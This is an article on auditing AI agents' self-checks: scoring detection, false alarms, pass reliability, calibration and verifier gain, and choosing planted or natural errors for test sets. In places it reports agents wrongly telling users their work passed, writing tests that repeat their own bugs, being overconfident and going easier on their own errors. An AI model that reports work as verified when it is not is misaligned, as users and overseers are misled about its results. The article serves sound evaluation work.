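# Auditing the self-checks of AI agents: test design and statistical validity

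## What a self-check is and what an audit of it must find out

A self-check is an AI model's judgement of whether its own work is correct. Language models now write software, analyse data and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They often finish by testing or rereading their result and reporting that it works, and the person who receives the report has to decide how far to rely on it. An audit provides evidence for that decision. The auditor gathers outputs, establishes independently which are correct, and compares the results with the model's judgements.

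In an invented example, an office manager asks a model for a function that counts the days in a leave request, including both the first and last day. A request from Monday 3 March to Friday 7 March should come to five days. The model's function subtracts the first date from the last and returns four, which is an off-by-one error. The model then writes and runs a test, which passes, and reports success.

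### How an agent works in a session

The model in this story acts as an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and seeing their results. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary program that assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model issues and then calls the model again.

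The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to put whatever the model needs from earlier steps into the next input, which is called the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the context holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands, standing instructions and saved notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and the model can see its whole history. So when the agent tests the leave function, its context contains the manager's request, the code, and the agent's own earlier remark that the length of a leave is the last date minus the first.

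Real sessions don't always fit the definition. When a long session fills the available space, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, and early details can be lost. A fresh session, which holds the work to be checked but not the history that produced it, may also start with other information. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file and up to 200 lines of notes that the agent saved earlier. If one of those notes gave the wrong rule for counting leave, the fresh session would start with that error.

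An agent can also behave differently each time it runs on the same task. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token and repeat itself exactly, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still cause differences. These differences grow in an agent because each reply goes back into the context and affects the next one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found that runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9%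 at least once and 15.5% every time.

Other papers also report different results from identical runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 scenarios passed in some of five identical runs and failed in others. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical spread between runs of a single pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. These figures describe the work rather than the check, but a check is model output too, so the leave function could pass one check and fail the next with nothing changed.

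### Four kinds of self-check

In the simplest self-check, the model rereads its reasoning and answer in the same session and judges whether the answer holds. The check adds only the model's own text to the context. The agent may reread "last date minus first" next to the manager's request and notice that the two conflict, or it may approve the sentence again.

The model can also produce a fresh answer and compare it with the first, instead of rereading the first. The best-known version is self-consistency, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as working through the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. If a second attempt at the March request gives five days, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

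A test run with tools gives the model information it did not write, such as a compiler's error message. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent wrote a full proof, ran the compiler, got an error at line 13, rewrote the faulty step and compiled again without errors. That result settles whether the proof is valid, because Coq compiles only valid proofs. The computer also runs the leave function's test faithfully, but passing it doesn't settle whether the function is correct, because the agent chose the dates and the expected number.

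Finally, the model can review the work in a new session. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends this for code because a fresh context will not be biased toward code the model has just written. Versions of this check differ in what the reviewer sees. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared four conditions on 30 pieces of work: the full history, the full history plus an earlier review, the original request plus the work, and the work alone. It favoured the work alone, but a re-analysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant advantage over review in the original session. In the leave example, a reviewer who sees only the code may have no way of knowing that the manager wanted something else, because subtracting one date from another is a correct way to count hotel nights.

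### Four outcomes

Whatever form the check takes, two facts matter about each case: whether the output was correct and what the check concluded. Together they give four outcomes.

| | The check reports an error | The check passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| The function is wrong (3–7 March gives 4) | Detected error: the agent tries a one-day leave, gets 0 and reports a bug | False acceptance: the agent's test expects 4, gets 4 and passes |
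| The function is right (3–7 March gives 5) | False alarm: the agent's test expects 4, gets 5 and reports a bug | Correct pass: the agent's test expects 5 and gets 5 |

The story above ended in a false acceptance because the test contained the same mistake as the function. False alarms also do harm, because an agent that acts on one will change a correct function into a wrong one. A reviewer's instructions can cause false alarms. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

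Studies use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a wrong solution that the check accepts. In studies of code review, it usually means a false alarm, where the check reports a problem that isn't there. Some checks also end without a verdict, because a test times out or crashes for an unrelated reason. Luo and colleagues found that this happened in fewer than 1% of attempted checks.

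### Starting a check, detecting the error, repairing it

Self-correction takes at least three abilities: the agent has to start a check, the check has to expose the error, and the agent has to repair it. Luo and colleagues measured each separately for ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the run up to that point in a clean environment and used the benchmark's official grader to score the solution as it was before the agent checked or changed anything.

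The agents started a check in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, although the standard instructions didn't tell them to. The checks detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors detected. These are averages over ten quite different models, but the drop after the first step is too large to be an accident of averaging.

If anything, the detection figure overstates how often agents caught their errors. The annotation rules counted an error as exposed whenever a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice. If the agent ran the leave function on a one-day request, got 0, and moved on and reported success, the error would count as exposed, but the manager would still be wrongly told that the function works.

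Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, add a stage between detection and repair, in which the model locates the faulty step. When an outside grader identified the wrong answers for the models, their method of returning to the first faulty step and continuing from there brought gains of 15 to 31%. They attribute much of the earlier disappointment with self-correction to failures of detection.

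### From self-refinement to unprompted checking

That disappointment followed optimism in 2023, when several methods seemed to show that a language model could improve its answers by criticising them. Self-Refine had the model comment on its own response and rewrite it, Reflexion stored written reflections on earlier attempts, and RCI had the model repeatedly criticise and improve its answer. In October of that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked why, if a model can correct its answer, it did not give the correct one to begin with.

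"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% correct to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wording of the review request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 percentage points on GSM8K after a first round that told it to report any serious problems, but only half a point after one that asked it to verify whether the answer was correct. Every model except GPT-3.5 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so half a point is one question and the smaller differences in the study mean little.

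Huang and colleagues also explained where the earlier gains had come from. The evaluations of RCI and Reflexion had used the true answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose to 84.3% instead of falling. Work on debate between copies of a model had not compared debate with a plain majority vote using the same number of responses. With nine responses each, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. In one Self-Refine task, writing text that includes a long list of given words, the first prompt had not clearly required every word to appear. When the prompt made this requirement clear, the first attempts scored 81.8%, above the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reported after correction, and a round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

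The finding was narrower than the title, since it concerned only reasoning without outside feedback, and the same paper recommends feedback from running code. The paper also measured accuracy after the rewrite, which mixes detecting errors with repairing them. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) dispute even the narrower finding in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that a range of openly available models corrected them as they continued writing. Both results can be true, because an inserted error may not be one the model would have made itself, and may be easier for it to spot.

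Meanwhile, phrases such as "let me check" became common in model outputs. Lu and colleagues searched the outputs of 21 models for such phrases and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. But these phrases don't show that a model actually checked its answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) followed the successive answers within a model's reasoning and found that over 90% of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking after it had answered, and all five corrections were to the formatting.

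Those models had no tools. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied in 2026 could run commands in a terminal, and their average accuracy rose from 31.93% at the first complete solution to 57.34% at the end of the run. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because Huang and colleagues allowed that outside feedback could help, and a terminal provides it. Their result therefore doesn't prove that today's agents gain nothing from checking their work. Even with the gain, nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed the check, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that the agents' verdicts are reliable.

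### The questions for an audit

For a given agent and a given kind of check, an auditor has to find out:

- what share of wrong outputs the check reports as wrong, what share of correct ones it flags, and how often an output that passed is in fact correct
- whether the errors in the test resemble those the agent makes in real work
- which outputs are really wrong, and how far to trust whoever or whatever decided that
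- what the checker had in its context, and whether a fresh session changes the verdict
- whether the check repeats the reasoning that led to the error, as the agent's test of the leave function did
- whether the same check would reach the same verdict again, and how many cases it takes before the measured rates mean much.

An auditor cannot answer any of these questions from an agent's usual score, the share of tasks it finishes correctly. That score counts the tasks the agent got right at the first attempt, plus those it later corrected, minus those it later made wrong, so an agent with excellent first attempts can score well even if its check is poor. In the measurements by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.5 finished 78.65% of tasks correctly, but its checks detected only 49.60% of its wrong solutions. The small model Qwen3.5-9B finished 26.60% correctly and detected 69.75% of its wrong solutions.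 The four agents with the highest final scores had the four lowest detection rates. Nobody could have guessed these detection rates from the final scores, but they don't show that GPT-5.5 is the worse checker, because each agent was checking its own mistakes and a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to detect.

The leave function shows the same thing on a single task. A grader that runs it on 3 to 7 March gets four and records a failure. It would record the same failure if the agent had never tested the function, or had found the bug and repaired it incorrectly.

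## Scoring a self-check

An auditor scores the check rather than the task by counting the cases in each of the four outcomes and converting the counts to rates. Each of the three basic rates is a conditional probability, the share of cases with one property among those that have another. The vertical bar means "given that".

- detection rate = P(the check reports an error | the output is wrong)
- false-alarm rate = P(the check reports an error | the output is correct)
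- pass reliability = P(the output is correct | the check passes it)

The detection and false-alarm rates are conditional on whether the output is correct, which the auditor knows but the user doesn't. A user, such as a manager who has just received a function that passed its check, has only the verdict and so needs pass reliability, which is conditional on that verdict.

The names of these rates also depend on which case is called "positive". Samanta and colleagues treat an error as positive, so their recall is the detection rate and their specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Lu and colleagues treat a correct output as positive, so their true positive rate is one minus the false-alarm rate and their precision is pass reliability.

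### Why accuracy misleads

A hypothetical check detects 60% of wrong outputs and passes 90% of correct ones. An auditor runs it on 1,000 outputs from a weak agent, 30% of which are correct, and on 1,000 outputs from a strong agent, 90% of which are correct.

| | Weak agent (300 correct, 700 wrong) | Strong agent (900 correct, 100 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that pass | 270 | 810 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 280 | 40 |
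| All outputs that pass | 550 | 850 |
| Pass reliability | 49% | 95% |
| Share of objections that are justified | 93% (420 of 450) | 40% (60 of 150) |
| Accuracy of the check | 69% | 87% |

The check is equally good in both columns, but a pass is right only about half the time for the weak agent and nearly always for the strong one. Objections, however, are less reliable for the strong agent. Most of its flagged outputs are fine, so a person who acted on every objection would mostly be changing correct work.

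Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

pass reliability = p(1 − F) / [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − D)].

The effect is large in real agents. In the terminal study by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B detected more of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but only 30% of the solutions it approved were correct, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Qwen's figure was lower because it got just 12% of its first complete solutions right, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5.

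Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also changes with the mix of correct and wrong outputs. In both columns, the check is less accurate than giving the same verdict every time. Always answering "wrong" scores 70% on the weak agent's outputs, and always answering "correct" scores 90% on the strong agent's.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from practice in which two model judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. The judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher accuracy than the one that caught 76%, because it raised about half as many false alarms on the far more numerous harmless responses. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that pass. Any constant verdict scores 50% on this measure, and the invented check scores 75% for both agents.

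Their argument is about comparing models by the pass rates a judge gives them. The two agents above really differ by 60 percentage points, but their pass rates of 55% and 85% differ by only 30. The check multiplies the difference by D − F, which is 0.5 here and is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Both measures weight D and F equally, which may be wrong for deciding which outputs to accept. The judge that Collot and colleagues prefer caught 16 more violations but raised 64 more false alarms, and whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

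Average rates can also hide broken checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check agents' work, and the programs that rejected everything produced 88–96% of each model's false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 20% might mean that every check rejects a fifth of correct work, or that a fifth of the checks reject everything. The second problem is much easier to find and fix.

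The invented example keeps D and F fixed when the agent changes, but a real check's D and F may change too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often the standard tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accept wrong programs. The rate was 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for those by GPT-4o. So an auditor shouldn't measure D and F on one agent and combine them with another agent's p.

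### Ability and readiness to object

A check that objects more often detects more errors but also raises more false alarms, so a higher detection rate doesn't by itself show that the check has become better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, measures this ability separately from the check's readiness to object.

The theory assumes that each output gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the bell curves for wrong and correct outputs overlap, so the checker needs a threshold above which it objects. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the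 standard formulas:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

A check with 80% detection and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0, while one with 60% detection and 7.6% false alarms has the same d′ (0.25 + 1.43 = 1.68) but a c of 0.59. Both distinguish faulty work from sound work equally well, but the second needs more evidence before it flags a fault. Textbooks call a positive c "conservative", which is confusing in an audit because a check with a positive c is lenient towards the work.

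The threshold still matters a great deal to the user. On 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the 80% check would catch 80 errors and raise 180 false alarms, while the 60% check would catch 60 and raise 68.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for models that check step-by-step mathematics solutions. Qwen3.6-27B told wrong solutions from correct ones better than Ministral-3-14B did, although Ministral detected more of the wrong ones (96.9%, against 90.8% for Qwen). Ministral also objected to 69.1% of the correct solutions, against 18.5% for Qwen. By the formulas above, d′ is about 1.4 for Ministral and 2.2 for Qwen. The paper's main finding, that an earlier audit in the conversation makes a checker more lenient, also requires both rates, because a fall in false alarms alone could equally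 be a gain in ability.

A change in d′ is harder to measure than a change in c. d′ is the difference between the z-transformed hit and false-alarm rates, while c is minus half their sum, so the standard error of d′ is twice that of c when the auditor measures the two rates on separate outputs. With a small sample, an auditor can therefore detect a change in threshold but miss an equally large change in ability, so finding no significant change in d′ is weak evidence that the ability stayed the same.

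The formulas can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite. The usual correction is to add half a case to the count and one case to the total, so 20 errors detected out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

They also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models that answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The widths differed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. If the curve for wrong outputs were 1.67 times as wide as the curve for correct ones, a check with 80% detection and 20% false alarms would detect 69% of errors once its threshold was changed to bring false alarms down to 7.6%. Its d′ would rise from 1.7 to 1.9 with no gain in ability. Small differences in d′ between checks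 with very different thresholds therefore mean little.

### Scores for graded confidence

Some checks return a number, such as an 80% chance that the function is correct, instead of a verdict. The auditor can choose a cutoff and count any lower number as an objection. Each cutoff has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

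The area under this curve, often written AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains this as a bet. If three correct functions get 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones get 70% and 50%, the correct function ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. With equally wide bell curves, d′ is √2 times z(area), so a d′ of 1.68 corresponds to an area of 0.88. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion.

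The area doesn't depend on the assumption of bell curves, so it is a useful check on conclusions that do. Cacioli used a version of d′ that allows the curves to have unequal widths, and concluded that Mistral-7B-Instruct discriminates better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1.97 against 1.39 on trivia questions. But Mistral has the smaller area in the same results, 0.713 against 0.773. I expect the areas to be the safer guide, since Mistral's d′ fell to around 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the confidence scores differently.

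The area depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves the area unchanged. A model is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is correct, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share correct, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

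In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, but estimates made before the work began tended to be better at ranking successes above failures, although the differences weren't always significant. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. The models were generally overconfident, but for all eight models and every kind of self-assessment, the area under the ROC curve was better than the 0.5 expected by chance, ranging from 0.53 to 0.93.

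An auditor with labelled cases can correct overconfidence by mapping each stated confidence to a lower one, but this doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time and always states 22% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find the failures because it is the same for every case.

When a self-check ranks answers only moderately well, a model that uses it to reduce errors must also withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that withholds its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The model has to discard 52% of its correct answers if the area under the curve is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85.

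An area computed over many tasks can also make the check look better than it is, because an agent that merely recognises easy tasks will tend to be more confident when it succeeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore also compares successes and failures on the same task. For a model that judges software patches, Iyengar found an area of 0.79 over all tasks and 0.75 within tasks. An auditor can use the overall figure when deciding which finished tasks a person should review, and the within-task figure when choosing among several attempts at one task.

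### Unresolved checks and misplaced objections

Detection and false-acceptance rates depend on how the auditor counts checks that end without a verdict. Suppose a check flags 54 of 100 wrong outputs, passes 36 and times out on 10. Its detection rate is 54% by the definition that Luo and colleagues use, but would be 60% if the auditor dropped the timeouts. With the timeouts included, the false-acceptance rate is 36%, so the two rates add up to 90% instead of 100%.

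Dropping unresolved checks is risky because they may not be a random sample. Code that hangs during a test is probably wrong more often than code that finishes. It is better to report the unresolved share separately for correct and wrong outputs, and then to score each unresolved check by what the agent does next. If the agent reports success after a timeout, the timeout should count as a pass, because the user sees the same result.

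A check can also correctly reject an output for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent rejects the leave function because of a badly chosen variable name. A score based on verdicts counts this as a detection, although the agent hasn't noticed the off-by-one error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri score detection this way, without requiring the model to find the faulty step. This scoring is enough if the check is used only to decide whether to accept the work, but not if it is also used to guide repairs.

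The models Samanta and colleagues tested reached a correct answer 2.7 times as often when they went back to a point before the first real error as when they left the error in place. Part of this difference may be because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to fix. The reference error positions are also uncertain, because the three Claude models used to label them all chose the same step in only 68% of cases. Even so, an audit of a check used to guide repairs should report how often the check locates the error correctly, separately from its detection rate.

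### Verifier gain

Some systems use the check as a filter, so that the agent keeps making new attempts until one passes. For this use, Lu and colleagues define

verifier gain = pass reliability − the agent's unaided accuracy.

On each attempt, the chance of an output that is correct and passes is p(1 − F). The chance that any output passes is s = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − D). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a passed output is correct, however many attempts came before it, and this is the pass reliability. Without the check, the chance of a correct output is p. Subtracting p and simplifying gives

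verifier gain = p(1 − p)(D − F) / s.

So filtering helps whenever the check rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones, but it helps little if the agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The invented check gains 19 percentage points with the weak agent and 5 with the strong one. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of attempts is 1/s. Here that is 1.8 for the weak agent and 1.2 for the strong one.

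Most systems limit the number of attempts. Iyengar shows that if a system makes at most N attempts and a run in which nothing passes counts as a failure, the success rate is pass reliability × [1 − (1 − s)^N]. For the weak agent this is 27% with one attempt, 45% with three and 49% with ten. The one-attempt rate is lower than the 30% the agent would get without the filter, because the check discards some correct outputs and nothing replaces them. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

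Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to compare checkers across model families. They tested it on all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per problem and keeping the last one if none passed the check. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairings, but the correlation doesn't show that the improvement will be as large as the formula predicts.

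The real gain may be smaller, because the formula is exact only for a single task or for tasks that are all equally hard. If the weak agent always solved 30% of its tasks and never solved the rest, the rates over all outputs would be unchanged. The calculated gain would still be 19 points, but the real gain would be zero. On a task the agent can't solve, the attempts end only when the check accepts a wrong output. Real agents fall between these two cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time, but Iyengar reports that it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

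Verifier gain also assumes that the agent starts again after each rejection. If the agent repairs the rejected output instead, the result depends on how good the repair is, which the formula leaves out.

### Which measure to report

The best headline measure for an audit depends on the decision it informs, but the audit should always publish how many correct and how many wrong outputs the check passed, flagged and left unresolved. Readers can then calculate any measure based on verdicts and see how few cases some of those measures rest on.

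| Decision | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Whether to rely on an output that passed | Pass reliability, at the share of correct outputs expected in use |
| Whether the check misses too many errors or wastes too much review time | Detection rate and false-alarm rate, together |
| Whether a new prompt made the check more able or only stricter | d′ and c |
| Whether to compare agents by how often their work passes | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J, measured for each agent |
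| Which outputs a person should review first | Area under the ROC curve |
| Whether to take a stated 80% literally | Calibration error |
| Whether to retry until something passes | Verifier gain, with success rates for individual tasks |
| Whether to let the agent repair what it flags | Share of errors located correctly, and share repaired |

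## Choosing the errors to test on

A detection rate is an average over the wrong outputs in the test set, so it depends on which ones the auditor chose. The auditor can plant an error, for example by taking a correct function that counts days of leave and deleting the "+ 1" that includes the last day. The auditor can also collect natural errors by asking the agent to write many such functions and keeping the ones it gets wrong.

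Planting errors takes little work, and the auditor knows exactly what is wrong and where. If an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, the auditor has to label about 1,000 outputs to find 100 natural errors, but can plant 100 errors in 100 correct outputs. However, users need to know how the check handles the agent's own mistakes, and planted errors may be easier to notice or unlike the ones the agent makes.

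### Building the test set

To collect natural errors, the auditor runs the agent on tasks like those it will do in use and freezes each output by saving an exact copy that no later step can change. Otherwise the agent might fix a bug without reporting it, and the auditor couldn't measure detection separately from repair. Freezing also lets several checkers judge identical work. The auditor then labels every output and keeps the correct ones to measure false alarms. The checker sees the outputs one at a time, with any sign of authorship removed, because a model may treat work differently if it is identified as the model's own.

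Which errors are available to test on also depends on when the auditor freezes the agent's work. Luo and colleagues froze the first complete solution. If the auditor freezes the final output instead, the only errors left are those that remain after the agent's own checks. These errors are suitable for testing an additional review, but not for testing the checks the agent has already run. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain so little from an extra self-check because they already check themselves while solving.

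To plant errors, the auditor starts from outputs known to be correct, changes one thing in each, and confirms that the change breaks something, since some changes don't. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 planted changes that an extended set of tests had failed to catch. Nine left the program equivalent to the original, so a checker would have been right to pass them, but 49 were serious bugs. An auditor who discards every change that the tests miss would therefore throw out many of the subtlest errors and make the check look better than it is.

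### Planted errors are usually easier to detect

The cleanest comparison of natural and planted bugs comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each buggy module had a correct counterpart for the same specification, and the reviewer saw only one of the two. Forty-two designs had both a natural bug, made by a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and a planted one, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers passed the buggy module in 28 of 504 reviews with natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 with planted ones (1.8%). False alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%, as expected, since the correct modules were the same in both cases.

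An audit that used only planted errors would have understated false acceptance by a factor of three. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the 504 judgements cover only 42 natural bugs, and a few hard ones could account for most of the misses. The natural bugs also came from models weaker than most of the reviewers, so the gap may well be larger for a current agent's errors.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a far bigger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, but it is harder to interpret. Five models reviewed 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real proposed changes (pull requests) that fixed bugs. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were justified, fell from 0.847 on the planted bugs to 0.066 on the real ones. But the real changes had a median of 117 lines, against 5 for the planted ones. The real bugs were also labelled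 automatically from the lines each fix had altered, in changes that also contained reformatting. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor, but their data can't separate the effect of size from that of source, because no planted case was longer than 40 lines and nearly all the real ones were longer than 50.

Making planted errors resemble natural ones is of limited help. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognize planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku, then tested them on errors made by versions trained only on correct solutions. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for gemma-3 on multiplication. The smallest fall was from 100% to 78%.

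Wu and colleagues' error generator could reproduce, digit for digit, over 95% of the natural multiplication errors they sampled. So the planted errors were of the right kind, but they were probably in the wrong places, because they were planted at random steps and natural errors occur where the model tends to go wrong. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on the planted errors, so the size of the drop won't apply to an ordinary agent. Still, an auditor who plants an agent's typical mistakes at random steps has not reproduced its natural errors.

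Asking a language model to write realistic errors distorts the test set in a different way. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 imitations for real student work and rated the imitations as more plausible than the real mistakes. But the imitations were mostly tidy, single mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while the students' errors were more varied. A set of planted errors can therefore be unrepresentative even when human reviewers find each error convincing.

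### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

Natural errors also differ from one model to another. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both solvers and checkers, giving 225 pairings. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the checkers judged eight of those answers, four correct and four wrong where possible. The detection rates cover only problems that every model got wrong at least once, to keep differences in difficulty out of the comparison.

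On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak solver, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language, and for nearly all the checkers. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the form of the errors. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later looks wrong.

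In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested more capable models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Each of the three models then judged its own solutions and those of the other two.

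All three models found Claude's errors the easiest to detect. Gemini detected the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and better on its own. At least part of Gemini's low detection rate was therefore due to its errors being hard for any model to find, rather than to a specific weakness in checking its own work. An auditor who tests only one model on its own work can't distinguish between these two causes.

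Pandit and colleagues also show how much a checker's score can fall from one set of natural errors to another. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade mathematical steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older set with solutions by weaker models, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's problems were also harder, so the use of stronger models to write its solutions doesn't explain the whole drop.

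A newer study, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), separates these influences better. Six models answered questions about medical images, then judged a fixed set of wrong answers from all six, each in a fresh session that hid which model had written the answer. The statistical analysis allowed for some checkers being more lenient than others and some models' errors being harder to catch. After these adjustments, it estimated that all six models were more likely to accept an error when it was their own.

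Checkers that are better at catching other models' errors may be worse at catching their own. Lu and colleagues found that, across 21 models, better problem solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer of those from other model families. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that false acceptance has to be measured on the generator's own errors.

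### Spectrum bias

Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem, called spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. A test can easily tell severely ill people from plainly healthy ones, but it makes most of its mistakes on the people in between.

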